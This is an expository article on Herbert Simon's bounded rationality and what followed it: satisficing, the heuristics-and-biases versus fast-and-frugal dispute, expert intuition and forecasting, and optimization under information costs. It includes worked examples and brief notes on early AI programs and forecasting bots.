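# Bounded rationality: Herbert Simon's theory and the rival schools that followed

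## Herbert Simon's theory and its first uses, 1947–1978

Bounded rationality is the proposal that a theory of rational choice should start from the information, computing power and time that decision makers actually have. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who also worked in economics, psychology and computer science, developed it from the 1940s onward. In his theory, a person considers options one after another and stops at one that is good enough. Economists of the time usually described a person who knows every option, foresees what each will lead to and chooses the best. Simon won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, and his idea has since spread through psychology, management and AI research, where researchers still disagree about what the term means.

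In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to his 1934–35 study of public recreation in Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's purpose but fought constantly over how much to spend on upkeep and how much on play supervisors. According to Simon's economics textbooks, they should have moved money from one to the other until the last dollar brought the same return in both. They couldn't, because nobody could measure what a dollar of either produced, and because one pictured a playground as a patch of green in a gray city while the other pictured a place where children play with adult help. So each judged the budget by a more immediate goal, toward which progress was visible. Simon called this habit subgoal identification and made it a theme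 of his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. He first used the phrase "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*.

### What a maximizer has to know

The rule that Simon wanted to replace is expected-utility maximization: choose the option with the highest sum of outcome values, each weighted by its probability. For an option *a* with possible outcomes *s*,

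EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × u(*s*)

where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that *s* follows if one chooses *a*, and u(*s*) is the value, or utility, of *s* to the chooser. Take a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility is just money, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. Raise the chance of losing to two thirds and it is worth nothing.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the rule its modern foundation in 1944. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions ranks the gambles as if by this sum. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. No outcome may be infinitely better than another. Mixing each of two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two the person prefers. The theorem describes the pattern of a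 person's preferences but gives no method for arriving at them, and Simon was interested in how people do that.

To apply the formula, a person would need a complete list of options, every possible outcome of each, a probability for every outcome, and a single scale on which to compare, say, salary with climate. They would then have to do the arithmetic. In a 1967 passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's architects, observed that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to follow the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

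In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon made the objection empirical. He knew of no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity carry out these computations. He conceded that introspection couldn't settle the matter, since the unconscious might be a better decision maker than the conscious mind.

### The 1955 model

Simon kept the elements of the classical theory but scaled back each one. A person considers only some of the available alternatives and knows only roughly which outcomes might follow from each. In the simplest version, the payoff is 1 if an outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't.

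The chooser first picks out some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an alternative that might lead to them. The chooser gathers information about that alternative to learn whether all its possible outcomes are satisfactory, and takes the first alternative that passes this test, without having to examine the rest. Simon soon named this procedure satisficing. He borrowed a term from psychology, the aspiration level, for the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes.

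Simon anticipated the objection that a house seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory would still rather have $25,000. He replied that sellers often can't compare the two offers, because they must accept or refuse one before the next arrives. He added that if extra money matters less and less above some point, a two-step payoff may be a fair approximation to the real one. The first reply is better, because the second works only if the seller's utility has that shape.

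Setting a minimum also works for goals that have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige can set a minimum for each and take a job that meets every minimum, without deciding how much salary a mild winter is worth.

Nothing so far guarantees that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. Simon therefore let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, until an option meets it. The chooser can also look for options that were not on the original list. Simon informally gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that were impossible to compute. They balked at the options he had given them and tried to invent safer ones. In this model, how far choosers widen the search before lowering their aspiration level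 depends on their persistence. Simon left the exact rule of adjustment open and called his own statement of it "a vague principle".

Simon used chess to estimate how much work such a procedure saves. With roughly thirty legal choices per turn, eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ continuations. Simon had to examine fewer than 100 when he looked for a line leading to a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's replies to it. He tried only two positions, so the figure is rough, but later studies of expert players pointed the same way. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon reported that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move and that they rely on a large memory for familiar patterns of pieces.

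Chess also shows that uncertainty can come from inside the chooser. Both players see the whole board, and the game involves no chance. In a passage that *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* quotes, Simon described any remaining uncertainty as an inability to compute.

### A house to sell in three days

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon analyzed the sale of a house, starting with how a maximizer would handle it. The following example is invented and can be checked by hand. An owner has three days to sell and receives one offer a day, with every amount between $10,000 and $20,000 equally likely. The owner can't return to a refused offer and must accept the third if the first two are refused.

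The maximizer works backward from day three. The average offer that day is $15,000, so on day two the maximizer accepts only offers above $15,000. Half of all offers are above that price, and those average $17,500. Reaching day two with the house unsold is therefore worth ½ × 17,500 + ½ × 15,000 = $16,250, which is the minimum to accept on day one. An offer exceeds that minimum with probability 0.375, and offers above it average $18,125. The expected sale price under the whole plan is 0.375 × 18,125 + 0.625 × 16,250, or $16,953.

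| Acceptance price, day one | Acceptance price, day two | Average sale price |
|---|---|---|
| $16,250 | $15,000 | $16,953 |
| $15,000 | $15,000 | $16,875 |
| $18,000 | $14,000 | $16,760 |
| $19,000 | $19,000 | $15,855 |

An owner who holds out for $15,000 on both days gives up $78 compared with the best plan. One who lowers the price by intuition, from $18,000 to $14,000, gives up $193. Holding out for $19,000 on both days loses about $1,100, because four times in five the owner still hasn't sold by day three and has to take whatever offer comes. Satisficing can do nearly as well as the best plan or much worse, depending in this case entirely on where the owner sets the standard.

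The maximizer needed the probability distribution of offers on every later day to find the two best prices. Simon thought real sellers rarely have anything like it. His seller settles on a price at which the house is sure to sell eventually, starts well above it, and adjusts as offers come in, without calculating probabilities. Suppose that buyers now offer between $8,000 and $13,000. A maximizer who still believes in the old range refuses everything for two days and ends with $10,500 on average, while the right prices would have averaged about $11,477. A fixed price of $15,000, which was a lucky choice for the old range because it fell in the middle, does exactly as badly. Only a seller who lowers the price in response to low offers can do better, and even that seller has very little to learn from in three days.

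### The chooser and the surroundings

The sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), examined the environment in which organisms choose. Simon asked how simple an organism's choice mechanisms could be and still produce the adaptive behaviour that psychologists observe. He imagined a creature that needs food, sees only a short way ahead and can survive only a limited time between meals. It wanders until it sees food and then heads straight for it.

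Whether such a crude rule keeps the creature alive depends on its environment. In an invented example, each move has a one in ten chance of bringing food into sight, and the creature can last ninety moves. The probability that it starves before the next meal is then 0.9⁹⁰, less than one in ten thousand. If the chance is only one in a hundred, it starves about 40 percent of the time. In *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the paper's model, seeing farther and moving directly matter a good deal where food is rare. Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize".

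Simon returned to this idea in *The Psychology of Thinking* with the example of an ant walking home across a beach. The ant's path, drawn on paper, is irregular and hard to describe, but its complexity comes from the beach, since the ant knows only roughly where home lies and deals with each obstacle as it reaches it. By 1972 Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell were using a comparison with scissors. *Embodying Bounded Rationality* quotes them as saying that scissors can't cut paper without two blades, and that a theory of thinking can't predict behaviour unless it covers both the task environment and the limits on how well people can adapt to it. People more often cite a 1990 version, quoted in *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, in which the blades are the structure of the environment and the computational capabilities of the actor.

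In 1976 Simon explained why most economists had been able to work with the environment alone. By rationality they meant what he called substantive rationality, in which behaviour is rational if it suits the person's goals under the given conditions. One example is choosing the cheapest diet that supplies set amounts of protein, vitamins and calories. Given the prices, there is one right answer, regardless of who works it out or how. Psychologists meant procedural rationality, in which behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

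Now take a salesman who wants the shortest route through many cities. A shortest route exists here too, but the number of possible routes grows so fast that no computer can list them, and telling the salesman to take the shortest is no help. What helps is a good method for finding a short one. (Programmers have since found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities in particular cases. They did it with cleverer procedures, which rather supports Simon.)

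A laboratory result from the same paper shows how the two standards differ. An experimenter shows people a random sequence of two symbols, one of which appears 70 percent of the time, and pays them for correct predictions. Always guessing the more common symbol would be right 70 percent of the time, but hardly anyone does this. People guess each symbol about as often as it appears, so they are right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. By the substantive standard, this is plainly a mistake. As a procedure, it looks like a search for a pattern, which is reasonable to try on most sequences but useless on a random one.

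### Companies that aim at targets

Simon first studied organizations, and the theory had its first sustained use there. In *Administrative Behavior* he had already listed the ways managers shape employees' decisions, which Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) gives as division of tasks, standard practices, authority, channels of communication and training. Two later books described the behaviour of the firm in more detail: *Organizations* (1958), by the political scientist James March and Simon, and *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and March.

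In these books, a company runs mostly on standard procedures. A clerk reorders stock when it falls to a set level, without working out the best order each time. Managers set targets, typically for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and each target serves as an aspiration level. While results meet the target, people leave things as they are. When results fall short, they search for a solution, starting close to the problem and to current practice. A fall in sales, for example, leads to questions for the sales department and small changes in the sales plan. If the search turns up nothing, they tend to lower the target.

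Cyert and March also noticed that in good years firms pay their members more than it takes to keep them, for example through generous wages or dividends. They called the excess organizational slack. It works as a cushion, since a firm in trouble can cut it first.

Cyert and March tested this kind of account on a department store. They studied how one department set its prices and wrote the routine as a computer program. For ordinary goods, the rule was to divide the cost by 0.6 and round to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $12 would sell for $19.95. On a sample of 197 invoices, the program got 188 prices right to the penny, about 95 percent.

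The program reached that striking score without a demand curve. But the score is narrower evidence than it looks, because a program that copies a department's markup rule ought to predict its markups. The program doesn't explain why the divisor was 0.6, and its predictions would look the same if the store had drifted over the years toward its most profitable markup.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory needs good enough predictions and can do without realistic assumptions. Simon replied that economists who accepted this were themselves settling for good enough: "They believe that businessmen maximize, but they know that economic theorists satisfice." He also argued that the predictions in question didn't distinguish between the theories. Demand usually falls as prices rise, as it would if consumers maximized. But Gary Becker, who himself favoured maximization, had shown in 1962 that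 the same would happen if consumers followed many other rules, largely because a price change alters what they can afford. Simon added that researchers can watch firms decide, so they needn't rely on market totals. He acknowledged that the field evidence consisted mostly of case studies, and that although nearly all of them fitted the behavioural picture, nobody yet knew how to use them for a formal test.

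Simon accepted optimization as a tool. With Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, he devised a rule for factories that must balance inventories against swings in production and employment. Solving the exact problem required too much computation, so they treated all costs as quadratic and got a simple linear rule that a company could use. The rule is optimal for the simplified factory and may be satisfactory for the real one. A manager can instead look for a satisfactory plan in a more realistic model. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

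### Programs that search

From the mid-1950s Simon spent more and more of his time working on computers with Newell, who was then at the RAND Corporation. They and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. A program could in principle generate every valid proof in turn until it found the right one, but this would take too long to be practical. The Logic Theorist worked backward instead: to prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book, according to the introduction to a 2010 reprint of Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*.

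Their next program, the General Problem Solver, used what they called means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that reduces differences of that sort. If something blocked the action, removing the obstacle became a subgoal. Newell and Simon's example was a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, so the parent needs to get one from a repair shop. *Allen Newell*, in *This Could Be Important*, describes both programs as collections of such human tricks.

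This method, heuristic search, uses rules of thumb to steer the program toward promising possibilities and leaves the others unexplored. It puts the 1955 model into practice, and it suits theorem proving because any valid proof will do. Simon (1995), in *Artificial intelligence*, contrasted it with "brute force disciplined by mathematics", the method of programs that solve equations. Those programs are guaranteed to reach the answer to any desired accuracy. Heuristic search gives up that guarantee but can handle problems with vague goals and no tidy mathematical structure.

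Their early results emboldened Simon and Newell to make four forecasts for the next ten years. The forecasts appear in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the text of an address Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The first was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*). The others were that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that a computer would write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

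The lecture's broadest claim, that computers would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, had no ten-year limit. In the passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), the only date is "a visible future". Simon was still correcting readers in 1998, when he insisted in an email, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, that the forecasts had nothing to do with the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for human in conversation. Psychologists were slow to follow Simon and Newell's lead. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, they did so only after they had grown used to processing their data on personal computers.

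In 1968 the strongest chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *simon-newell-1958*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. It did so by examining many millions of positions a second, far more than Simon's hundred.

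## Whether mental shortcuts harm or help judgment: the dispute since the 1970s

Simon had argued that people get by without working out the best option, but he had measured very little about how often their judgment goes wrong. Around 1970 two Israeli psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, began to measure it. They concluded that people judge probabilities by heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information, and that these rules lead to predictable errors. From the late 1980s the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of the supposed errors weren't errors, and that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses all of the information.

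### Inferring the shortcut from the error

Kahneman and Tversky took their method from the study of perception. The same mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one, so people must judge distance partly by how sharp the outline is. They likewise asked questions that could be answered with a fact or a rule of probability, looked for mistakes that most people made in the same direction, and inferred the mental shortcuts behind them. This work became the heuristics-and-biases programme.

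In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) analyzed in detail one of their best-known questions. A taxi hits someone at night and drives off, in a city where 85 percent of cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that under such conditions the witness names the right colour 80 percent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

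Picture 100 such accidents, with cabs in the same proportions as in the city. Fifteen involve Blue cabs, and the witness correctly says "Blue" for 12 of them. The other 85 involve Green cabs, and the witness wrongly says "Blue" for 17. So the witness says "Blue" 29 times and is right 12 times. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(Blue | witness says Blue) = (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 12/29, or about 41 percent

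The typical answer is 80 percent, which is just the witness's accuracy. Yet people can use the mix of cabs, known as the base rate, since almost everyone answers 15 percent when there is no witness. Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version in which the two companies are the same size but Green cabs are in 85 percent of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, but the median answer fell to 60 percent, presumably because people now infer that Green drivers are careless.

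Experts make the same mistake. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard estimated the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, when one person in a thousand has the disease and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. In a group of a thousand, about 50 healthy people and one sick person would test positive, so the chance is about 2 percent. Eleven of the 60 got this right, and almost half said 95 percent.

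The other famous question, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), is about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first.

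Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to representativeness, a heuristic in which people judge the probability of something by how well it matches a stereotype. In a separate test of this explanation, one group of students ranked eight statements about Linda by how well each fitted her, and other people ranked them by probability. The two sets of average rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

The error was hard to remove. When the first option read "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller more likely. Asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent picked the feminist bank teller. Statistical training helped more. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error.

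In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) used Simon's phrase to describe this work as a study of the bounded rationality of intuitive beliefs and choices. In one of his examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Half of a group of Princeton students said that the ball costs 10 cents (it costs 5). Kahneman said that people are often content with a plausible answer that comes to mind quickly, which sounds a lot like Simon's satisficing. In a 2003 version of the lecture for economists, he credited Simon with the earlier idea. Simon had wanted a theory that could do without the optimum, but Kahneman said there that his own research mapped the biases separating people's beliefs and choices from optimal ones.

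### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer also claimed to be continuing Simon's work. Like Simon, he wrote his heuristics as procedures that a computer can run. He and Daniel Goldstein designed one called take-the-best and, in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), tested it on questions about which of two German cities is larger.

Someone who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. Someone who has heard of both compares them on one cue at a time, starting with the most valid. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among pairs in which only one city has the feature. The person chooses based on the first cue on which the cities differ, and guesses if there is none.

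Suppose someone judges whether Dortmund or Wiesbaden has more people by checking a shortened list of cues in order: national capital, a team in the top football league, state capital, university. Neither city is the national capital, so the person moves to the next cue. Dortmund has a top football team and Wiesbaden doesn't, so the person picks Dortmund and stops searching. That is correct, since Dortmund has about twice as many people. The person never checks the state capital cue, which favors Wiesbaden, the capital of Hesse. The same rule wrongly picks Leverkusen over Wiesbaden, because Leverkusen has a top team but fewer people.

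Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) ran a broader test on 20 data sets, with subjects from school dropout rates to the fertility of fish. They compared take-the-best with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting cues, and with tallying, which just counts the cues in favour of each option. They fitted each method to half of the cases in a data set and tested its predictions on the other half.

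| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted new ones worst. The margins were small, and the researchers had reduced the cues to yes-or-no form, which discarded detail that regression could have used. Still, anyone who thinks of heuristics as inferior substitutes for the proper method would have expected take-the-best to lose.

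### Why leaving out information can help

The explanation comes from statistics. A method's average squared error on new cases has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off the method's predictions are on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. No method can remove the noise.

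Suppose a cue deserves a weight of 1, and that estimating the weight from *n* past cases is right on average but has a variance of 40/*n*. Ignoring the cue means giving it a weight of 0, which produces a squared error of 1. With ten past cases, estimating the weight produces an average squared error of 4, so ignoring the cue is much better. With a hundred cases, the average squared error from estimating falls to 0.4, so estimating is better. Take-the-best has a similar advantage in small samples because its user needs only the order of the cues and never estimates how they combine.

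Take-the-best sometimes loses nothing even with unlimited data. In *The rationality wars*, a memoir of the dispute, Gigerenzer (2024) cites a proof that no linear model can beat take-the-best when the weights of the cues fall off steeply enough. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, a city that leads on the first cue can't lose its lead, because the other three add up to only 7, so weighing all the evidence gives the same answer as stopping early. Gigerenzer adds that his group later found data sets on which simple heuristics matched or beat machine-learning methods such as random forests. Those findings show that such environments exist, but not how common they are.

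Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accepted the results but rejected the conclusion drawn from them. They proved that Bayesian inference becomes tallying or take-the-best when the reasoner starts with an infinitely strong assumption about how the cues work. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no such assumption. Methods between the two extremes give doubtful information less weight without discarding it, and in every simulation at least one of them did better than either extreme.

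Take-the-best does well because it builds in a strong assumption that happens to suit many environments, not because it ignores information. A milder version of the assumption suits them better, but someone has to find the right strength and then do the arithmetic. Take-the-best may still be the better choice for a person working by hand or in their head, which is the kind of person Simon had in mind.

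### The 1996 exchange

The two sides argued directly in *Psychological Review* in 1996. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, accused Gigerenzer of attacking a caricature of their views. Gigerenzer (1996) replied in the same issue with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*.

Much of the argument was about which norm applies to a single event. Many statisticians are frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. On that view, "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" means nothing, so nobody can get it wrong. Gigerenzer also objected that his opponents imposed a rule without considering how people understood the question. "Probable" can mean plausible in ordinary English. In several studies, between 20 and 50 percent of people seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist.

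Kahneman and Tversky called this position "normative agnosticism" and found it far too permissive. They argued that someone who gives both an event and its opposite a 99 percent probability has surely made a mistake. A surgeon who is 99 percent confident of each patient's recovery but is right only 75 percent of the time has surely made one too.

Wording explains some of the Linda answers, but it less easily explains the responses to a dice bet in the 1983 paper. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and an experimenter rolled it twenty times. Players won $25 if the sequence they chose turned up. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence, although it was the worse bet on any theory of probability because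 it can't appear unless the shorter one does too.

Gigerenzer has a better case on the taxi problem. He cites the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought that using the base rate there would be a fallacy. The question gives the shares of Blue and Green cabs in the city, but not their shares in accidents of this kind, which are the relevant figures. Even so, the typical answer of 80 percent would be right only if a Blue cab were nearly six times as likely as a Green one to have such an accident. That answer is hard to defend, but 41 percent also depends on an assumption the question doesn't state, that Blue and Green cabs are equally likely to have such accidents.

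The two sides also disagreed about why frequencies improve judgment. Gigerenzer had found that people do much better when a question concerns numbers of cases, as in the count of 100 accidents above. If researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error rate drops from about 85 percent to 20 percent or less. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that they had discovered this effect themselves in 1983, and argued that it occurs because counting makes it easy to see that one group lies inside the other.

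Kahneman and Tversky tested this by putting the questions to separate groups of students, who were told to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. One group estimated how many were bank tellers, and the median answer fell between 13 and 20. The other estimated how many were bank tellers and active feminists, and the median answer was more than 50. Gigerenzer objected that nobody had contradicted themselves, since no one answered both questions. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the second group gave the higher estimate. The students were still judging by resemblance, and asking for frequencies had only helped people notice the conflict when they saw both questions together.

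For problems like the taxi and the medical test, the most thorough evidence is a meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017), which pooled 226 results from 35 articles. On average, people solved 4 percent of the problems when given probabilities and 24 percent when given frequencies. Teaching helps far more. Gigerenzer's *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) reports that 21 percent of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram means from probabilities, and 87 percent could after learning to turn them into frequencies. After a two-hour course, college students went from 10 to 90 percent correct on similar problems, and the improvement lasted for three months. Since a short course can fix these errors, they aren't much like optical illusions, which persist even when the viewer knows better.

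Gigerenzer's remaining complaint was that representativeness and the other heuristics are too vague to test. A psychologist can attribute the neglect of base rates to representativeness, but can also explain too much weight on base rates by saying that people started from the base rate and failed to adjust. Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure representativeness without defining it, by asking one group how well Linda fits each description and another how probable each description is. This method works, and it could have failed, so the idea can be tested. But it doesn't predict which heuristic people will use on a new problem, and in 2024 Gigerenzer still found the underlying process "nebulous".

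Take-the-best is precise enough to be tested, and it has partly failed. Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks (2003) let people buy cues one at a time before choosing between two companies' shares. Some followed the rule, but many kept buying cues after the point at which the rule required them to stop.

### How much of the dispute is real

The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002) that the quarrel was largely an illusion. Rhetoric aside, they thought, both sides believe that people reason badly about some problems and well about others. Gigerenzer answers that they missed the point, because the dispute is about what counts as good reasoning. Kahneman and Tversky judge beliefs by coherence, meaning consistency with the rules of logic and probability. Gigerenzer's standard is ecological rationality, which counts a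 rule of thumb as rational if it works well in the environment where people use it.

The philosophers are mostly right about the facts. By 1996 both sides accepted that people make fewer errors when problems are stated as frequencies, but still make some. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the disagreement over confidence was "normative, not descriptive".

The difference in standards matters in fewer cases than the tone of the debate suggests. Players who choose the longer dice sequence are incoherent and likely to lose money, so they fail both standards. The standards lead to different judgments when someone's incoherence does no harm, or when someone is coherent but wrong. Peter Vranas, in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, sees even less disagreement between the two sides. On his reading, Gigerenzer accepts that some norms apply to single events, but objects that his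 opponents took their own norms for granted.

If success is the standard, it matters whether incoherence harms people outside the laboratory. Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig (2016) searched the literature on several supposed biases and found little or no evidence linking them to lower income, worse health or less happiness. But as Gigerenzer concedes, a lack of evidence for harm isn't evidence that there is none, and laboratory studies of this kind seldom track participants' lives outside the laboratory.

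### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had a more productive argument with Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studied how experienced people decide on the job, a field called naturalistic decision making. Klein had found that fire crew captains rarely compare options, because usually only one comes to mind. They imagine carrying it out and go ahead if it seems workable, much as people do in Simon's theory.

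In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues the expert sees predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire captains usually meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't, however sure they feel.

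Feedback doesn't always correct errors of judgment. In an experiment that both sides cited in 1996, people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned the right answer each time. One disease was three times as common as the other, but according to Kahneman and Tversky, people later estimated how often each symptom went with each disease as if the two were equally common. Gigerenzer pointed out that the experimenters themselves had said people underused the base rate rather than ignored it, though that would still be an error after 250 rounds of feedback.

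Forecasters of world events show what happens when both conditions improve. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected predictions from 284 political experts over almost two decades. He reported in 2005 that they had trouble beating crude rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Few of them had ever kept score. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament with shorter-range questions and a numerical score for every forecast. A common scoring rule takes the squared gap between the forecast and the result, so a forecast of 80 percent costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. (This is also a practical answer to the frequentist objection, since it grades probabilities of single events.)

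Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues won the tournament. Their best forecasters stayed good from year to year, which luck alone wouldn't explain. About an hour of training, which included advice to start from the base rate of similar cases, made forecasts roughly 6 to 11 percent more accurate. The results fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but the winning forecasters also worked in teams and were a select group, so it's unclear from the tournament how much the feedback contributed. They also didn't rely much on intuition, and many of them calculated their estimates.

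AI systems now forecast about as well as such people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but 20 points a year earlier. If both teams are close to the limit of what anyone could predict about these events, neither should pull far ahead in later rounds. If the bots keep improving on the same kinds of question, the professionals' remaining errors came partly from their own limits, not only from an irregular world.

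## The best behaviour for an agent with limited computation, 1961–2026

Kahneman and Tversky measured people against the rules of probability, and Gigerenzer measured simple rules against complicated ones. Neither comparison shows the best that someone with limited time and computing power could do. One answer, which economists have had since 1961, is to treat information as a cost, like rent or wages, and maximize as before. This approach, called optimization under constraints, later spread to computer science and psychology.

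### Paying for information

In February 1959, 27 Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, used such figures to ask how long a buyer should shop around. He answered that the buyer should keep searching until the cost of one more visit equals the saving it is likely to bring.

In George Stigler's 1961 example, half of all sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. The lowest price a buyer finds averages $2.50 after one visit, $2.25 after two, $2.125 after three and $2.0625 after four, so each extra visit saves half as much as the one before. If a visit costs 10 cents, the buyer should make the third, which saves 12.5 cents, but not the fourth, which saves 6.25 cents.

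Like Simon's house seller, this buyer stops before seeing every price. But the buyer has to know how widely prices vary to calculate when to stop. Stigler admitted that someone in a wholly new market would have no idea, and left that problem to others.

Stigler's buyer pays to obtain information. Today much of it is free, and the difficulty is taking it in. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled a person as a communication channel that can carry only so much, using the measure of information that the engineer Claude Shannon had devised for telephone lines and the like. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, write the person's problem as

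maximize E[U(*y*, *x*)] − λ × I(*y*; *x*)

Here *x* is the unknown state of the world, such as the demand for a product, and *y* is the action, such as the price a manager sets. U(*y*, *x*) is the payoff from that action in that state, and E is its average over everything that might happen, given the person's initial beliefs. I(*y*; *x*), the mutual information, is how much the person's uncertainty about *x* falls, on average, in the course of choosing *y*. Finding out which of two equally likely things is true takes one bit. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes λ as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information. The person chooses what to notice and how precisely, which determines how closely the action follows the state.

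In an invented example, a correct guess between two equally likely options pays $10, and information costs $5 a bit. Someone who pays no attention is right half the time and earns $5 on average. Someone who makes certain of the answer earns $10 but spends $5. The best plan is to be right 80 percent of the time, which takes only 0.28 bits and leaves $6.61. If the price doubles, the best accuracy falls to 67 percent. (With payoff *v* and price *c* per bit, the best odds of being right are 2^(*v*/*c*) to 1.)

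Mistakes are therefore part of the best plan, and people should make fewer of them when more is at stake. Most theories of costly information predict this, as Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge. A more distinctive prediction is that people will often consider only a few of the available actions. A manager who could charge any price may do best to switch between a regular price and a sale price, because making finer distinctions would take attention.

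### The cost of deciding how much to think

Someone choosing a pension plan might spend an evening comparing plans. If they take that time into account, they face the harder problem of deciding both which plan to choose and how long to compare plans first. Solving that problem also takes time, and accounting for this time creates a third problem, and so on without end. The economist John Conlisk set out this regress in 1996, and Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* discusses it while questioning whether optimizing is always rational.

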